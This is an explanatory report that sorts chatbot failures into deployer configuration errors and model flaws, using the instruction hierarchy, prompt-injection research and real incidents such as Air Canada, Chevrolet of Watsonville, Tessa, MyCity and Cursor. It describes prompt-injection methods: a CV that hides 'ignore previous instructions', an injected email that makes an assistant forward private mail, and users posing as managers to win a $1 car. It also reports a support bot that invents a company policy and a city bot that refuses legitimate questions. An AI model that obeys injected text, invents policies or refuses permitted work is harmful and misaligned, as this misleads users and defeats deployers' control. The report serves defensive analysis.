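# Configuration errors by non-specialists as a cause of chatbot safety failures

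## What gets configured, by whom, and how to tell a configuration error from a model flaw

A chatbot on the website of a shop, a school or a town council usually runs on a large language model trained by another company, the model provider. The organisation that offers the chatbot to its users, the deployer, configures it without retraining the model. Configuration means writing standing instructions, supplying documents, switching on filters (separate checks that block or change inputs or outputs) and connecting the chatbot to other software. Often a vendor sells the deployer a ready-made chatbot or website plugin built on the provider's model.

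Deployed chatbots sometimes promise refunds that do not exist, disclose private data or do unrelated work for strangers at the deployer's expense. The cause may be a configuration error, in which missing, wrong or contradictory settings make the chatbot do something its deployer did not want. Or it may be a model flaw, in which the model itself fails, for example by inventing a fact or failing to follow a clear instruction. A common explanation is that the chatbots were configured badly by non-specialists, meaning people without training in machine learning or security, however skilled they are in their own field. Judging that explanation requires knowing what can be configured and who configures it.

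### One question on its way through a chatbot

In a hypothetical example, a customer tells a kitchenware shop's chatbot that the kettle she bought five weeks ago leaks and that she would like to return it.

A visitor's message first passes through the vendor's code. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examines 17 chatbot plugins used on more than 10,000 websites and describes two arrangements. Some plugins run on the deployer's own web server and call the model provider directly, using an access key the deployer pays for. Others send the message to the vendor's servers, and the vendor calls the provider and charges the deployer a subscription. In both arrangements, the vendor decides how the chatbot keeps track of the conversation and whether to check that the visitor hasn't tampered with that record.

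The software then puts the system prompt in front of the question. This is standing text that the chatbot receives before each conversation and that customers normally do not see. For the kitchenware shop, it might tell the chatbot to act as a friendly sales assistant and answer only questions about the shop's products. Many vendors supply a default template, a system prompt that the deployer may edit or leave as it is. The model provider can add its own message above the deployer's text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, notes that developers may not know such messages exist.

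The model can't reliably answer questions about this shop's returns policy unless the software supplies the policy. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software compares the question with a store of text fragments and adds the closest matches to the model's input. Some plugins add a whole page instead. The deployer chooses the sources, such as by uploading an FAQ or pointing a scraper at the shop's site. The vendor decides what the scraper takes from each page and how the software passes it to the model.

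The model produces output only at this point. The provider has already shaped its general behaviour in training. The deployer, or the vendor acting for it, has chosen the model from a menu and set its temperature, which controls how much the output varies between runs.

The model may call a tool, an outside program, to look up when the customer bought the kettle. The model writes the request, the program runs it, the result goes back into the conversation, and the model runs again. The shop switches the tool on, the vendor often supplies pre-filled text about when to use it, and the order database's administrator decides what data the tool may read or change.

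The filter comes last, if there is one. The provider, vendor and deployer can each run their own. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the system people use includes monitoring, policy enforcement and other layers as well as the model.

Before the customer gets an answer, the shop's owner has chosen some wording, some documents, a model and a tool. The owner had no say in how the plugin protects the conversation record or how the provider trained the model, and may not know that either was a choice.

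### Whose instructions count

The model receives all this material as one long text, and parts of it may conflict. Providers therefore train their models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which gives the system prompt more authority than user messages or retrieved text. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this approach in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They argued that models often gave a developer's instructions no more weight than text from a stranger. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of examples. When a lower-ranking instruction was compatible with the higher one, such as a user asking a car-sales bot to speak Spanish, the model learned to comply. When the two conflicted, such as a user telling the same bot that it is now a gardening helper, the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction, or to refuse if there was no other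 way to proceed.

OpenAI now distinguishes more ranks. Fixed "root" rules, which nobody can override, rank highest. System messages, which only OpenAI can supply, come next, followed by the deployer's system prompt, which counts as a "developer" message, and then the user's messages. Guidelines rank below the user and are defaults that context alone can override. Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants them some.

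Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the rule an exact form. Let *B* be the set of replies still permitted, and let *C* be the set of replies that a given role would accept. Start with all possible replies and go down the ranks, from system to developer to user to tool. At each rank *i*:

*Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ₋₁* ∩ *Cᵢ* if the two sets overlap; otherwise *Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ₋₁*

Each role may narrow the range of acceptable replies, but the chatbot should ignore an instruction that would leave none. If the shop's prompt restricts replies to its products and a customer asks for an answer in Spanish, the chatbot can follow both instructions by discussing the products in Spanish. A request for a computer program conflicts with the restriction, so the chatbot should ignore the request.

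If the owner forgot the products-only rule, programs are still in the permitted set. The customer's request narrows the choice to programs, and the chatbot writes one without breaching the hierarchy. By this formal definition, the owner is at fault and the model is not. The *Model Spec* sets a higher standard, because it asks the model to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter. In one of its examples, a recipe app's assistant should respond to a question about sports news by steering back to cooking, though its instructions don't forbid discussing sport. In another, a car salesbot should refuse to sell a car for $1 even without an explicit rule on minimum prices (a dealership's real chatbot agreed to much the same offer in 2023). By that standard, the model should have inferred the products-only rule, so the incident is both a configuration error and a model flaw.

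Models do not always meet either standard. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*, partly because no training covers every situation. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes models that internally give too much weight to a lower-ranking user request. Guo and colleagues point out that failures are also hard to diagnose, because a model may break a rule either because it ranked the instructions wrongly or because the task was too hard for it whatever the ranking. They made their training tasks easy enough that failures would mostly come from wrong ranking. Training on these tasks raised the rate at which GPT-5-Mini followed the higher-ranking instruction from 84.1% to 94.1%, averaged across 16 benchmarks. A deployer who kept the same wording would thus have seen fewer failures after a change that only the provider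 could make.

### Prompt injection

A prompt injection is text from a user or a document that gets a model to follow instructions its deployer did not give. It is direct when the user types it and indirect when it arrives inside other material, such as a web page or an email. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in his CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. The recruiter supplied the CV as data, but the model treats the hidden line as a command.

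The SQL of the title is a language for querying databases, and attackers have long used ordinary web forms to insert their own commands into databases. Programmers learned to prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data separate so that data is never run as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent separation, since they only predict the next piece of text from the text so far. Training a model to prefer some instructions over others lowers the risk but doesn't create a firm boundary, and he thinks it very possible that there will never be one. He is also wary of filters that look for known phrases, since an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways.

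Blame is harder to assign here because the weakness is in the model, where the deployer cannot remove it, but the deployer and the vendor decide what an injected instruction can reach. David C recommends that a model processing text from some party have no more privileges than that party has. A vendor can also unintentionally undo the provider's protection. Seven of the plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined inserted retrieved website text in the system role, which is meant for the developer's own instructions. If the kitchenware shop used such a plugin and it scraped customer reviews, a stranger's review would reach the model with the same authority as the shop's own rules.

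### Kinds of configuration error

*A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts prompt defects into six categories. *Specification and intent* covers vague, incomplete or contradictory instructions. *Input and content* covers false information in the prompt and hostile input from users. *Structure and formatting* includes failing to separate the developer's rules from the customer's text. *Context and memory* includes long conversations that push early instructions out of the model's context window. *Performance and efficiency* mostly covers slow and expensive prompts, so it seldom concerns safety. *Maintainability and engineering* covers prompts that people change without tests, records or a security review.

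The table sets the main kinds of configuration error beside these categories. All the examples are invented.

| Kind of error | Example from the kitchenware shop | Nearest category in Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | Nothing in the system prompt forbids the chatbot to offer discounts. | Specification and intent |
| Ambiguous rule | "Be generous with returns" leaves the time limit open. | Specification and intent |
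| Conflicting rules | One line forbids any mention of prices; another asks for the current price in every answer. | Specification and intent |
| Wrong or outdated source text | The shop now accepts returns for 30 days, but the document in the chatbot's store still gives 60. | Input and content |
| Filter too loose or too strict | A word list lets a reworded insult through, or blocks every question about kitchen knives. | None |
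| Excessive permissions | The tool for looking up orders can also issue refunds. | None |
| Untested change | The owner adds a holiday greeting, and nobody checks that the returns rule still works. | Maintainability and engineering |

The instruction hierarchy doesn't rank one conflicting price above the other, because both lines come from the same author at the same level. The model has to pick one, which may not be the one the owner meant.

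The taxonomy has no category for filters and permissions because it covers only prompts, which are one part of a configuration. It also doesn't include frequencies. Tian and colleagues built it from a literature review, grouping the defects that recurred in research papers and in the prompting guides of OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock service. They did not count defects in deployed chatbots, so having three rows of the table under specification and intent does not mean that most real errors belong there.

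OWASP, an open community that publishes guidance on software security, gives a fuller account of permissions. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* divides the problem into three: functions the chatbot does not need, functions with more access to other systems than they need, and high-impact actions taken without a person's approval. The entry defines the vulnerability by the damage that becomes possible, regardless of what made the model malfunction, so a vague prompt, an attack or a poor model can trigger it. Excessive agency was sixth in the 2025 list. For the 2026 edition, OWASP (2026) tested its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* now lists the risk third, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information, but the ranking does not show what share of incidents it causes.

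### The counterfactual test

One way to tell a configuration error from a model flaw is to ask whether the failure would have gone away if only the configuration, or only the model, had been different. Tian and colleagues take a step toward this by proposing to treat a defect as something observed in a specified setting, with a particular model family, text length limit, and criteria for success. A prompt that fails with one model may do well with its successor, so they want the taxonomy to carry version numbers.

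The test can be applied to an example from the 2025 OWASP entry. An assistant has access to a user's mailbox so that it can summarise incoming mail, but its plugin can also send mail. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them, searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. OWASP lists three remedies: a plugin that can only read mail, a login that permits only reading, or a rule that the user must approve every outgoing message. Any of these would have prevented the theft, but so would a model that ignored the hidden instructions, so the result of the test is yes for both the configuration and the model.

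The same thing happens with failure rates. In an invented example, a shop runs model A with a weak prompt, and 40% of its test conversations go wrong. Improving only the prompt cuts that to 5%, and so does switching only to a better model. Each change alone removes 35 of the 40 percentage points, or 87.5% of the failures. These percentages can't be read as the configuration's and the model's shares of the blame, because they add up to 175%.

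The arithmetic is correct. Of 1,000 conversations, 400 fail, and each change prevents 350 of those failures. If neither change causes new failures, at least 300 of the 400 are ones that either change alone would have prevented, so adding the two figures counts these failures twice.

Making the changes one after the other does not solve the problem. Suppose the better prompt and the better model together leave 1% of conversations failing (another invented figure). If the shop changes the prompt first, the prompt accounts for 35 of the 39 points gained, about 90%. If it changes the model first, the prompt accounts for only 4 points, about 10%. Averaging the two orders would give each change half, but that split would come from the averaging rule, not from anything in the chatbot. When each change is tested alone, the shares can also add up to less than 100%, because some failures may disappear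 only if both the prompt and the model improve.

There is no single figure for the share of chatbot failures caused by configuration, because the effects of the prompt and the model interact. Kaya and colleagues ran attacks on combinations of three system prompts and 11 models, and the benefit of a stricter prompt varied from model to model. Researchers can measure how many failures a given change to the prompt removes, with a given model and set of conversations. Even then, somebody has to decide what counts as a better prompt. The strictest prompt in that experiment explicitly prohibited coding, which one of the attacks demanded. A shop owner who had never heard of people using sales chatbots to write programs might not think of such a rule, though it is easy to write after an incident. Chance also matters, since the same model can fail on one run and succeed on the next. Kaya and colleagues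 repeated each set-up ten times, whereas a news report about one bad conversation describes a single run.

### Three questions that often get merged

The explanation "a non-specialist misconfigured it" combines separate claims about what caused a failure, what training the person behind it had and, by implication, who should have prevented it.

The counterfactual test checks whether the configuration caused the failure, but not whether its author was a non-specialist. Job titles are a poor guide to that, because someone can write software for a living without being a specialist in language-model security. Kaya and colleagues describe the plugins as products for "non-expert website builders", but professional software developers at the vendors misplaced the website text, and the researchers infer that these developers had a limited understanding of language-model security. David C likewise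 finds that even experienced web developers do not understand prompt injection well.

A non-specialist's configuration error may not be caused by their lack of training. The owner who left an outdated 60-day returns policy in the chatbot's documents has probably never studied machine learning, but replacing an old document does not require that knowledge. A specialist who had not heard about the new policy would have left the old one in place too.

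The plugin vendors could have prevented the failure more easily than the site owners. Eight of the 17 plugins accepted a conversation record from the visitor's browser without checking it, so a visitor could forge earlier messages. Those eight plugins served about 8,000 websites. Each vendor could fix the problem for all its customers with one change to its code, and the maker of the most widely used plugin did so after Kaya and colleagues reported it. Site owners had little chance of noticing the problem because none of the affected plugins showed forged messages in the dashboard where owners review past conversations.

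## Case reports: chatbots run by businesses and public bodies

Companies rarely publish the system prompt of a chatbot that has embarrassed them, so we have to apply the counterfactual test to real incidents using screenshots, company statements, reporters' own experiments, and occasionally a legal decision or an audit. The verdict is "configuration" or "model", depending on which change would have prevented the failure, or "both" if either change would have been enough. For several well-known incidents, the verdict is "unknown" because the public evidence doesn't support any of the other three.

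### Air Canada's bereavement fares

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot's answer, customers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page on the same site stating that Air Canada does not accept such requests after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the refund within a week and exchanged emails with the airline until February 2023 without success.

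In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, Christopher Rivers of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, which covered $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that he lost money by reasonably relying on it. Rivers found that the airline owed this duty because Moffatt was its customer. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. Some later accounts attribute that phrase to the airline. He held that the chatbot was part of the website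 and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. The airline pointed out that the correct rule was available elsewhere on the site. Rivers answered that it had not explained why the linked page deserved more trust than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

Rivers asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and found that it had not. The award would have been the same whether the wrong answer came from an out-of-date script, a badly worded document or a rule invented by a language model. Barry Sookman (2024), a Canadian technology lawyer, described the decision as an incremental development of older law on pre-programmed automated tools. The decision has limited authority because, as Business Law Today noted, the tribunal is not a court.

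The tribunal's decision does not establish that the chatbot hallucinated, meaning that a model made up a plausible answer, although commentators usually describe the case that way. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025), for example, reported remarks by a security executive who included it among the hallucinating chatbots that had made headlines. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, observed that it was unclear whether the chatbot used artificial intelligence at all. The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many customer-service chatbots still chose their answers from a set written by people.

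The date alone does not rule out a generative model, because OpenAI had offered GPT-3 to businesses since 2020. But the answer named a particular form, gave an exact deadline and contained a working link, which is easy to explain if somebody at the airline or a supplier wrote it. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and told Moffatt that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. That would fit a faulty script or a faulty source document equally well. It is not known whether a person or a model wrote the answer, so the cause of the failure is also unknown. If a person wrote it, the failure was a configuration error and there may have been no language model involved, but if a model made it up, the model caused the failure, perhaps along with the documents.

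New York City may soon write a comparable duty into its regulations. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reported that Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration proposed a rule in October 2026 requiring businesses to disclose when they use automated customer service, offer customers a person to talk to, and avoid repeatedly giving them irrelevant or incorrect information. Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, reported that a business would have to connect the customer to a human agent quickly if the chatbot could not fulfil the request. The duty would fall on the business that runs the chatbot, and the reported terms do not excuse a business when a vendor or model provider caused the error. Rules like this establish who must put things right for the customer and give the deployer a reason to find out what went wrong,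 but they do not require the deployer to publish what it finds.

### A vendor's product on a car dealer's website

In December 2023 Chris White, a musician and software engineer, was looking at electric cars on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California dealership, when he noticed that its chat window was "powered by ChatGPT". To see how general the chatbot was, he asked it for a computer program, and it wrote one. His screenshots spread, and other people joined in. One user got the chatbot to agree to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe, an expensive SUV, for $1. According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), the agreement was not legally binding. The Decoder described a subtler approach by another user, Colin Fraser, who posed as a manager at the dealership and told the chatbot what to offer. He got the price of a used Chevrolet down from $18,633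 to $17,300, with a weekend at a resort included.

Fullpath, which sells marketing and sales software to car dealers, made the chatbot. The company's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, estimated that several hundred dealers were using it. Fullpath quickly shut it down on the Watsonville site. The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer’s AI Chatbot Allegedly Sold A New Tahoe For $1* describes tests of what appeared to be the same product on other dealers' sites about a day after the first reports. The chatbot refused every question unrelated to cars, even when the question was disguised as one about cars. The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot* reports that a reporter who tried to buy an electric Blazer for $1 from a different dealer was also refused. Fullpath told the magazine that it had released an update the day before that identifies and bans pranksters.

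A vendor that builds on OpenAI's model is very unlikely to have retrained it in a day. The update almost certainly changed something around the model, such as the prompt, a filter or the list of blocked users, so the quick fix is fairly good evidence that configuration alone could stop this kind of misuse. The evidence would be stronger if somebody had tried the same questions on those other sites before the update, because some of the refusals may predate it. Business Insider read part of Fullpath's logs and confirmed that the chatbot had often rejected silly requests and insisted on discussing cars, so some restriction must already have been in place, but it worked only some of the time.

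It is not clear how often the chatbot failed. Horwitz said that far more attempts failed than succeeded. Fullpath said in a written statement that the chatbot had thwarted all of the more than 3,000 attempts made over the weekend. That is hard to reconcile with the screenshots, unless Fullpath was counting only attempts to extract dealership data, which it mentioned in the same sentence. The company did not publish the logs or a success rate.

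The model probably contributed as well, so the verdict is "probably both". A model that met the standard of OpenAI's current *Model Spec* would have turned down the $1 offer even with Fullpath's original settings.

The incident is a poor example of a configuration error by a non-specialist. General Motors stressed to The Autopian that the chatbot was a third-party tool that individual dealers had signed up for. A salesperson at Watsonville knew of some strange activity on the website but little else. No published account describes anyone at the dealership writing the chatbot's instructions. The dealership chose the product, and a software company decided how tightly to restrict it.

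The dealership also probably would not have lost before a tribunal like the one that heard Moffatt's claim. A claimant there must show that they reasonably relied on the statement, which would be difficult for someone who had spent the conversation coaxing the chatbot into a ridiculous price.

### Tessa, DPD and the effects of an update

Fullpath's update made its chatbot safer, but a vendor's update made Tessa less safe. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American non-profit, offered Tessa to the public as a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. Researchers at Washington University, Stanford and elsewhere developed it and wrote all its answers in advance. They did so because AI was not ready for this group of patients, Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a clinical psychologist who helped lead the team, told WYSU in *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023).

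Cass, a company that makes mental-health chatbots, operated Tessa for NEDA free of charge. In 2022, Cass carried out a "systems upgrade" that added a question-and-answer feature, which let a generative model write new answers. In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It soon recommended that she lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. NEDA took Tessa offline less than 24 hours after she sent in her screenshots.

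Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said that NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass never told the organisation about it, and in an interview that Futurism quoted, she said, "we did not authorize that." Both sides agree on the cause, so the first half of the counterfactual test is easy to answer. Without the generative feature, Tessa could not have composed the advice that Maxwell received. It is harder to tell whether a better model would have avoided giving it. Maxwell herself remarked that the advice might sound benign to most listeners, so the model would have had to consider who was likely to be asking. Neither organisation has published the instructions that Cass gave the model. The case counts as a configuration failure, though the model's contribution is unknown.

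In this dispute, the clinicians, who knew their patients, had chosen the cautious setting, and the technology company replaced it. This reverses the usual account, in which non-specialists introduce the error.

Fixed scripts had not prevented every problem with Tessa, though. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating-disorder organisation in Massachusetts, sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa encouraged her to choose "healthy snacks" over a bag of chips. Rauws said that this text was pre-scripted and had nothing to do with generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. Someone presumably wrote it, and a better model would not have changed that answer.

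DPD, a parcel delivery company, also blamed an update, but said almost nothing about what was in it. In January 2024, DPD's chatbot failed to help Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, find a parcel or reach a person. He then asked it to tell a joke, then to write a poem about how useless it was, and then to swear, and it did all three. According to DPD's statement, reported in The Independent's *Delivery firm’s AI chatbot swears at customer and criticises company*, an AI element had worked successfully in the chat for years, an error occurred after a system update, and the company immediately disabled the AI element.

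*AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) includes one user's view that such failures happen when companies adopt ChatGPT-based technology without understanding it. DPD's statement neither confirms nor refutes this, because an update might replace the model, remove a line from the system prompt or switch off a filter, and either DPD's staff or a supplier might carry it out.

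Before it swore, the chatbot told Beauchamp that it was not allowed to, which points toward a model flaw. If its instructions did contain that rule, the model broke it at a customer's request. But a model's description of its own instructions is weak evidence, because the model can invent it. The public record does not establish whether the configuration or the model was at fault, although DPD is often cited as an example of careless configuration.

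### Wrong answers about rules

New York City launched a chatbot in the autumn of 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. It ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service, and the city promised trusted information from more than 2,000 pages of its business website. The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) reports that when asked basic questions in March 2024, the chatbot answered that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, restaurants could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. All of this is illegal, apart from narrow exceptions. One reporter once got the correct answer about vouchers, but ten Markup staff members who asked the same question all got the wrong one.

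The cause of the wrong legal advice is unknown because the city has not published the text that its software retrieved for these questions. For example, the chatbot answered that no city regulation required businesses to accept cash, although the city council had passed such a law in 2020. It would be a model flaw if the model contradicted retrieved pages that mentioned the law, or if it made the claim without any source, though better documents would also have helped in the second case. It would be a configuration error if a retrieved page still gave the rules from before 2020 and the model repeated them accurately. Ten identical wrong answers make chance an unlikely explanation, but they do not show which of these three causes was responsible.

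The city first responded by putting a more prominent notice on the chatbot's web page, advising visitors to double-check the answers and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. Reporters for THE CITY (2024) then asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, and it said yes. Either nobody had added the warning to the chatbot's instructions or the model failed to follow it, and one test question would have revealed the contradiction.

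A few weeks earlier, Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, had mentioned the Air Canada case at a panel discussion and said, "That can't happen to government." The city's new notice asked business owners to check the chatbot against another page, much as Air Canada had expected Moffatt to do. Rivers had no such notice to consider, so his decision does not settle whether a notice would protect a deployer.

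By 2025 a different fault had become prominent, with the chatbot refusing questions it should have answered. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) examined the technology office's own analysis of 48 such questions, 23 of which the chatbot had failed to answer. When asked about trash collection, business licences and cash assistance, it replied that its knowledge was limited to New York City government topics, although all three are such topics. When the auditors asked twice about disposing of a restaurant's trash, the chatbot gave this refusal the first time and a detailed answer the second. It answered a question about summer camps for a "5 year old kid" but not one about a "kid 5 year old". Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" also changed the result.

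The refusals may have been a side effect of the earlier repairs. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city improved some answers after the 2024 reports but also appeared to limit the kinds of questions the chatbot would take. A restriction that blocks questions about business licences is too strict, and loosening it would have let them through. But a capable model should recognise that "nyc" and "NYC" are the same place, and the technology office attributed the inconsistency to generative AI. The restriction and the model probably both contributed to the refusals.

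The office and the auditors also disagreed about how accurate the chatbot was. The office reported accuracy of over 95%, based on the prompts for which its system had recorded a question and response. The auditors recalculated the figure from the number of questions asked and got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. The chatbot received more than 2,200 questions in July and August, but only 70 people rated an answer, and 50 of them gave it a thumbs down. Dissatisfied users may be more likely to leave a rating, so this 71% may not be representative of all answers. The auditors recommended structured testing for flaws. The office replied that it already did this and supplied a one-page summary of a test from 2023.

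Professionals helped build the chatbot. The software company Nuvalence worked on it with Kim's department, and Microsoft provided the AI service. The technology office oversaw the larger MyCity project, which included the chatbot, and hired about 50 vendors for that project. Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it was costing around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down.

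In April 2025 "Sam", the support chatbot for Anysphere's AI coding assistant, Cursor, invented a company policy. Customers who switched between devices were being logged out, and some of them wrote to the support address. Sam replied that this was expected behaviour under a new policy. One such email, which eWeek quoted, described a limit of one device per subscription as "a core security feature". Michael Truell, a co-founder of Anysphere, apologised on Reddit and said that the company was investigating a bug behind the logouts.

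The invented policy is a model flaw by definition, and unlike at Air Canada, the company confirmed that an AI system had given the incorrect answer. Better settings might also have prevented it. Anysphere could have given the chatbot a document with its real login rules, or told it to pass any unexplained fault to a member of staff. The company has not said whether it did either, so the verdict is "model", with configuration unknown. Letting the chatbot sign its emails with a human name was certainly Anysphere's choice. Some customers complained about that, and it probably made the invented policy more believable. Anysphere builds AI software, so unfamiliarity with language models is an unlikely explanation.

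### Scripts and word filters

The most direct evidence of a person writing the faulty text comes from Woolworths, the largest supermarket chain in Australia. In February 2026, customers complained that its assistant, Olive, had asked for their date of birth and then started talking about its mother, who was supposedly born in the same year. Woolworths attributed this to responses about birthdays that a team member had written for Olive several years earlier (RNZ, 2026).

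Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, suggested an explanation in the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026). When a customer entered something that looked like a birth date, an old decision tree probably matched it to a pre-written "fun fact". The customer would then have received that text regardless of which language model Olive, Woolworths' AI agent, used. Woolworths removed the scripts. This report classifies the failure as a configuration error.

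The company did not give the writer's job or training. Knowledge of machine learning was not relevant to the error, since the script evidently did what its author intended, but the product around it had changed. The University of Sydney's *Do Woolworths shoppers want Google AI adding items to buy?* (2026) reported that Woolworths had announced in January that Olive would move to Google's Gemini models and start assembling shopping baskets for customers who gave permission. A joke about a mother may have seemed harmless in a simple menu-driven assistant but unsettling in one that could hold a conversation, so somebody had to remember that the scripts were there.

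The statement may not explain everything customers saw. One user on X reported that Olive kept claiming to be a real person and talked about remembering its mother's angry voice, which seems to go beyond a fact about a birth year. Olive also got the prices of basic items wrong. Gal attributed these mistakes to a weak connection between the language model and a live price database. That would make them configuration errors too, but he was reasoning from how such systems generally work, not from an inspection of Olive.

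A year earlier, in January 2025, the financial-technology commentator David Birch asked a chatbot run by the British bank Virgin Money whether he could merge his two Virgin Money ISAs, which are tax-free savings accounts. The chatbot asked him not to use words like that and warned that it would not be able to continue the chat. A word filter seemed to have mistaken "virgin" for an obscenity, and most people understood the incident that way.

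*Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word 'virgin'* (Hogg, 2025) reports that the bank disputed this simple version, saying there was "more at work than just single word exception" without explaining what. A person familiar with the matter said that it was an older chatbot that used basic language processing, and Redi, the bank's newer chatbot, did not make the same mistake. So a modern language model was not the cause. The fault may have been in a hand-written list or in a simple classifier that scored the sentence as abusive. In either case, an exception for the bank's own name would probably have prevented it, so the verdict is "probably configuration". Either the bank or a supplier could have configured the chatbot. Virgin Money withdrew the older chatbot.

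### A teddy bear with few limits

Virgin Money's filter was too strict, but a chatbot in a toy was too permissive. In 2025 the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer organisation, tested four toys that contain AI chatbots. Their makers market them for children aged 3 to 12, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, performed worst. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Steps In After FoloToy's AI Teddy Bear Talks Inappropriate Sexual Topics* reported that the bear would explain where to find knives in the home and how to light matches. When the testers raised a sexual topic, Kumma discussed it at length. Engadget's *Sales of a teddy bear were suspended* quoted PIRG's report, in which the testers wrote that the bear escalated the detail and introduced "new sexual concepts of its own".

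Kumma ran on an OpenAI model that serves adults as well as children, and explaining how to light a match is harmless in most of its conversations. The toymaker has to specify that the listener may be three years old, or filter the replies before the toy speaks them. Engadget concluded that hard limits on subjects were apparently missing. The sexual content is harder to explain by a missing rule alone, because the testers introduced one topic and the model added others unprompted. If FoloToy's prompt said that the model was speaking as a children's toy, the model should have avoided sexual topics even without a list of banned subjects. The prompt is not public. The configuration and the model were probably both at fault, though this is more certain for the configuration.

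OpenAI treated the matter as the toymaker's responsibility. "We suspended this developer for violating our policies," a spokesperson told NPR (Michigan Public, 2025). FoloToy stopped selling its products and announced a safety audit. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reported that Kumma was on sale again by the following month and, in PIRG's new tests, no longer taught children to light matches or talked about sexual kinks. The repair took weeks, whereas Fullpath's took about a day. FoloToy's repair is weaker evidence about the cause than Fullpath's, because FoloToy had time to change the model as well as the settings, and PIRG could only observe the result. PIRG also found that other toymakers' guardrails made their toys more suitable for children than ordinary ChatGPT, but varied in effectiveness.

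In the table, "probably" marks a verdict based on inference about the settings rather than an explanation from someone who had seen them.

| Case | What went wrong | What is documented about the cause | Who wrote the faulty part | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada, 2022 | Wrong advice on claiming a refund after travel | The airline admitted "misleading words"; the technology is unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
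| Tessa, scripted answer, 2022 | "Healthy snacks" advice | Cass blamed pre-written text | Disputed; the research team denies it | Configuration |
| Tessa, generated answer, 2023 | Weight-loss advice to a person with an eating disorder | Cass had added a generative feature | Cass, the vendor | Configuration; model's part unknown |
| Chevrolet of Watsonville, 2023 | Computer code on request; a Tahoe for $1 | Fullpath issued an update; reporters met refusals about a day after the first reports | Fullpath, the vendor | Probably both |
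| DPD, 2024 | Swearing and a poem against the company | DPD cited an error after a system update | Unknown | Unknown |
| MyCity, legal advice, 2024 | Approval of illegal business practices | Reporters reproduced the answers; the retrieved text is not public | Unknown; the city and its vendors built the chatbot | Unknown |
| MyCity, refusals, 2025 | No answer to questions within its scope | Auditors found that wording and repetition changed the result | The city's technology office and vendors | Probably both |
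| Virgin Money, 2025 | Reprimand for using the bank's name | The bank cited more than a single-word rule in an older chatbot | Unknown | Probably configuration |
| Cursor, 2025 | An invented login policy | Anysphere confirmed an incorrect answer from its AI | No person; the model generated it | Model; configuration's part unknown |
| Kumma, 2025 | Dangerous and sexual content in a children's toy | Limits on subjects were apparently missing | FoloToy, the toymaker, for the settings | Probably both |
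| Olive, scripts, 2026 | Talk about the chatbot's "mother" | Woolworths confirmed old, human-written responses | A Woolworths team member | Configuration |
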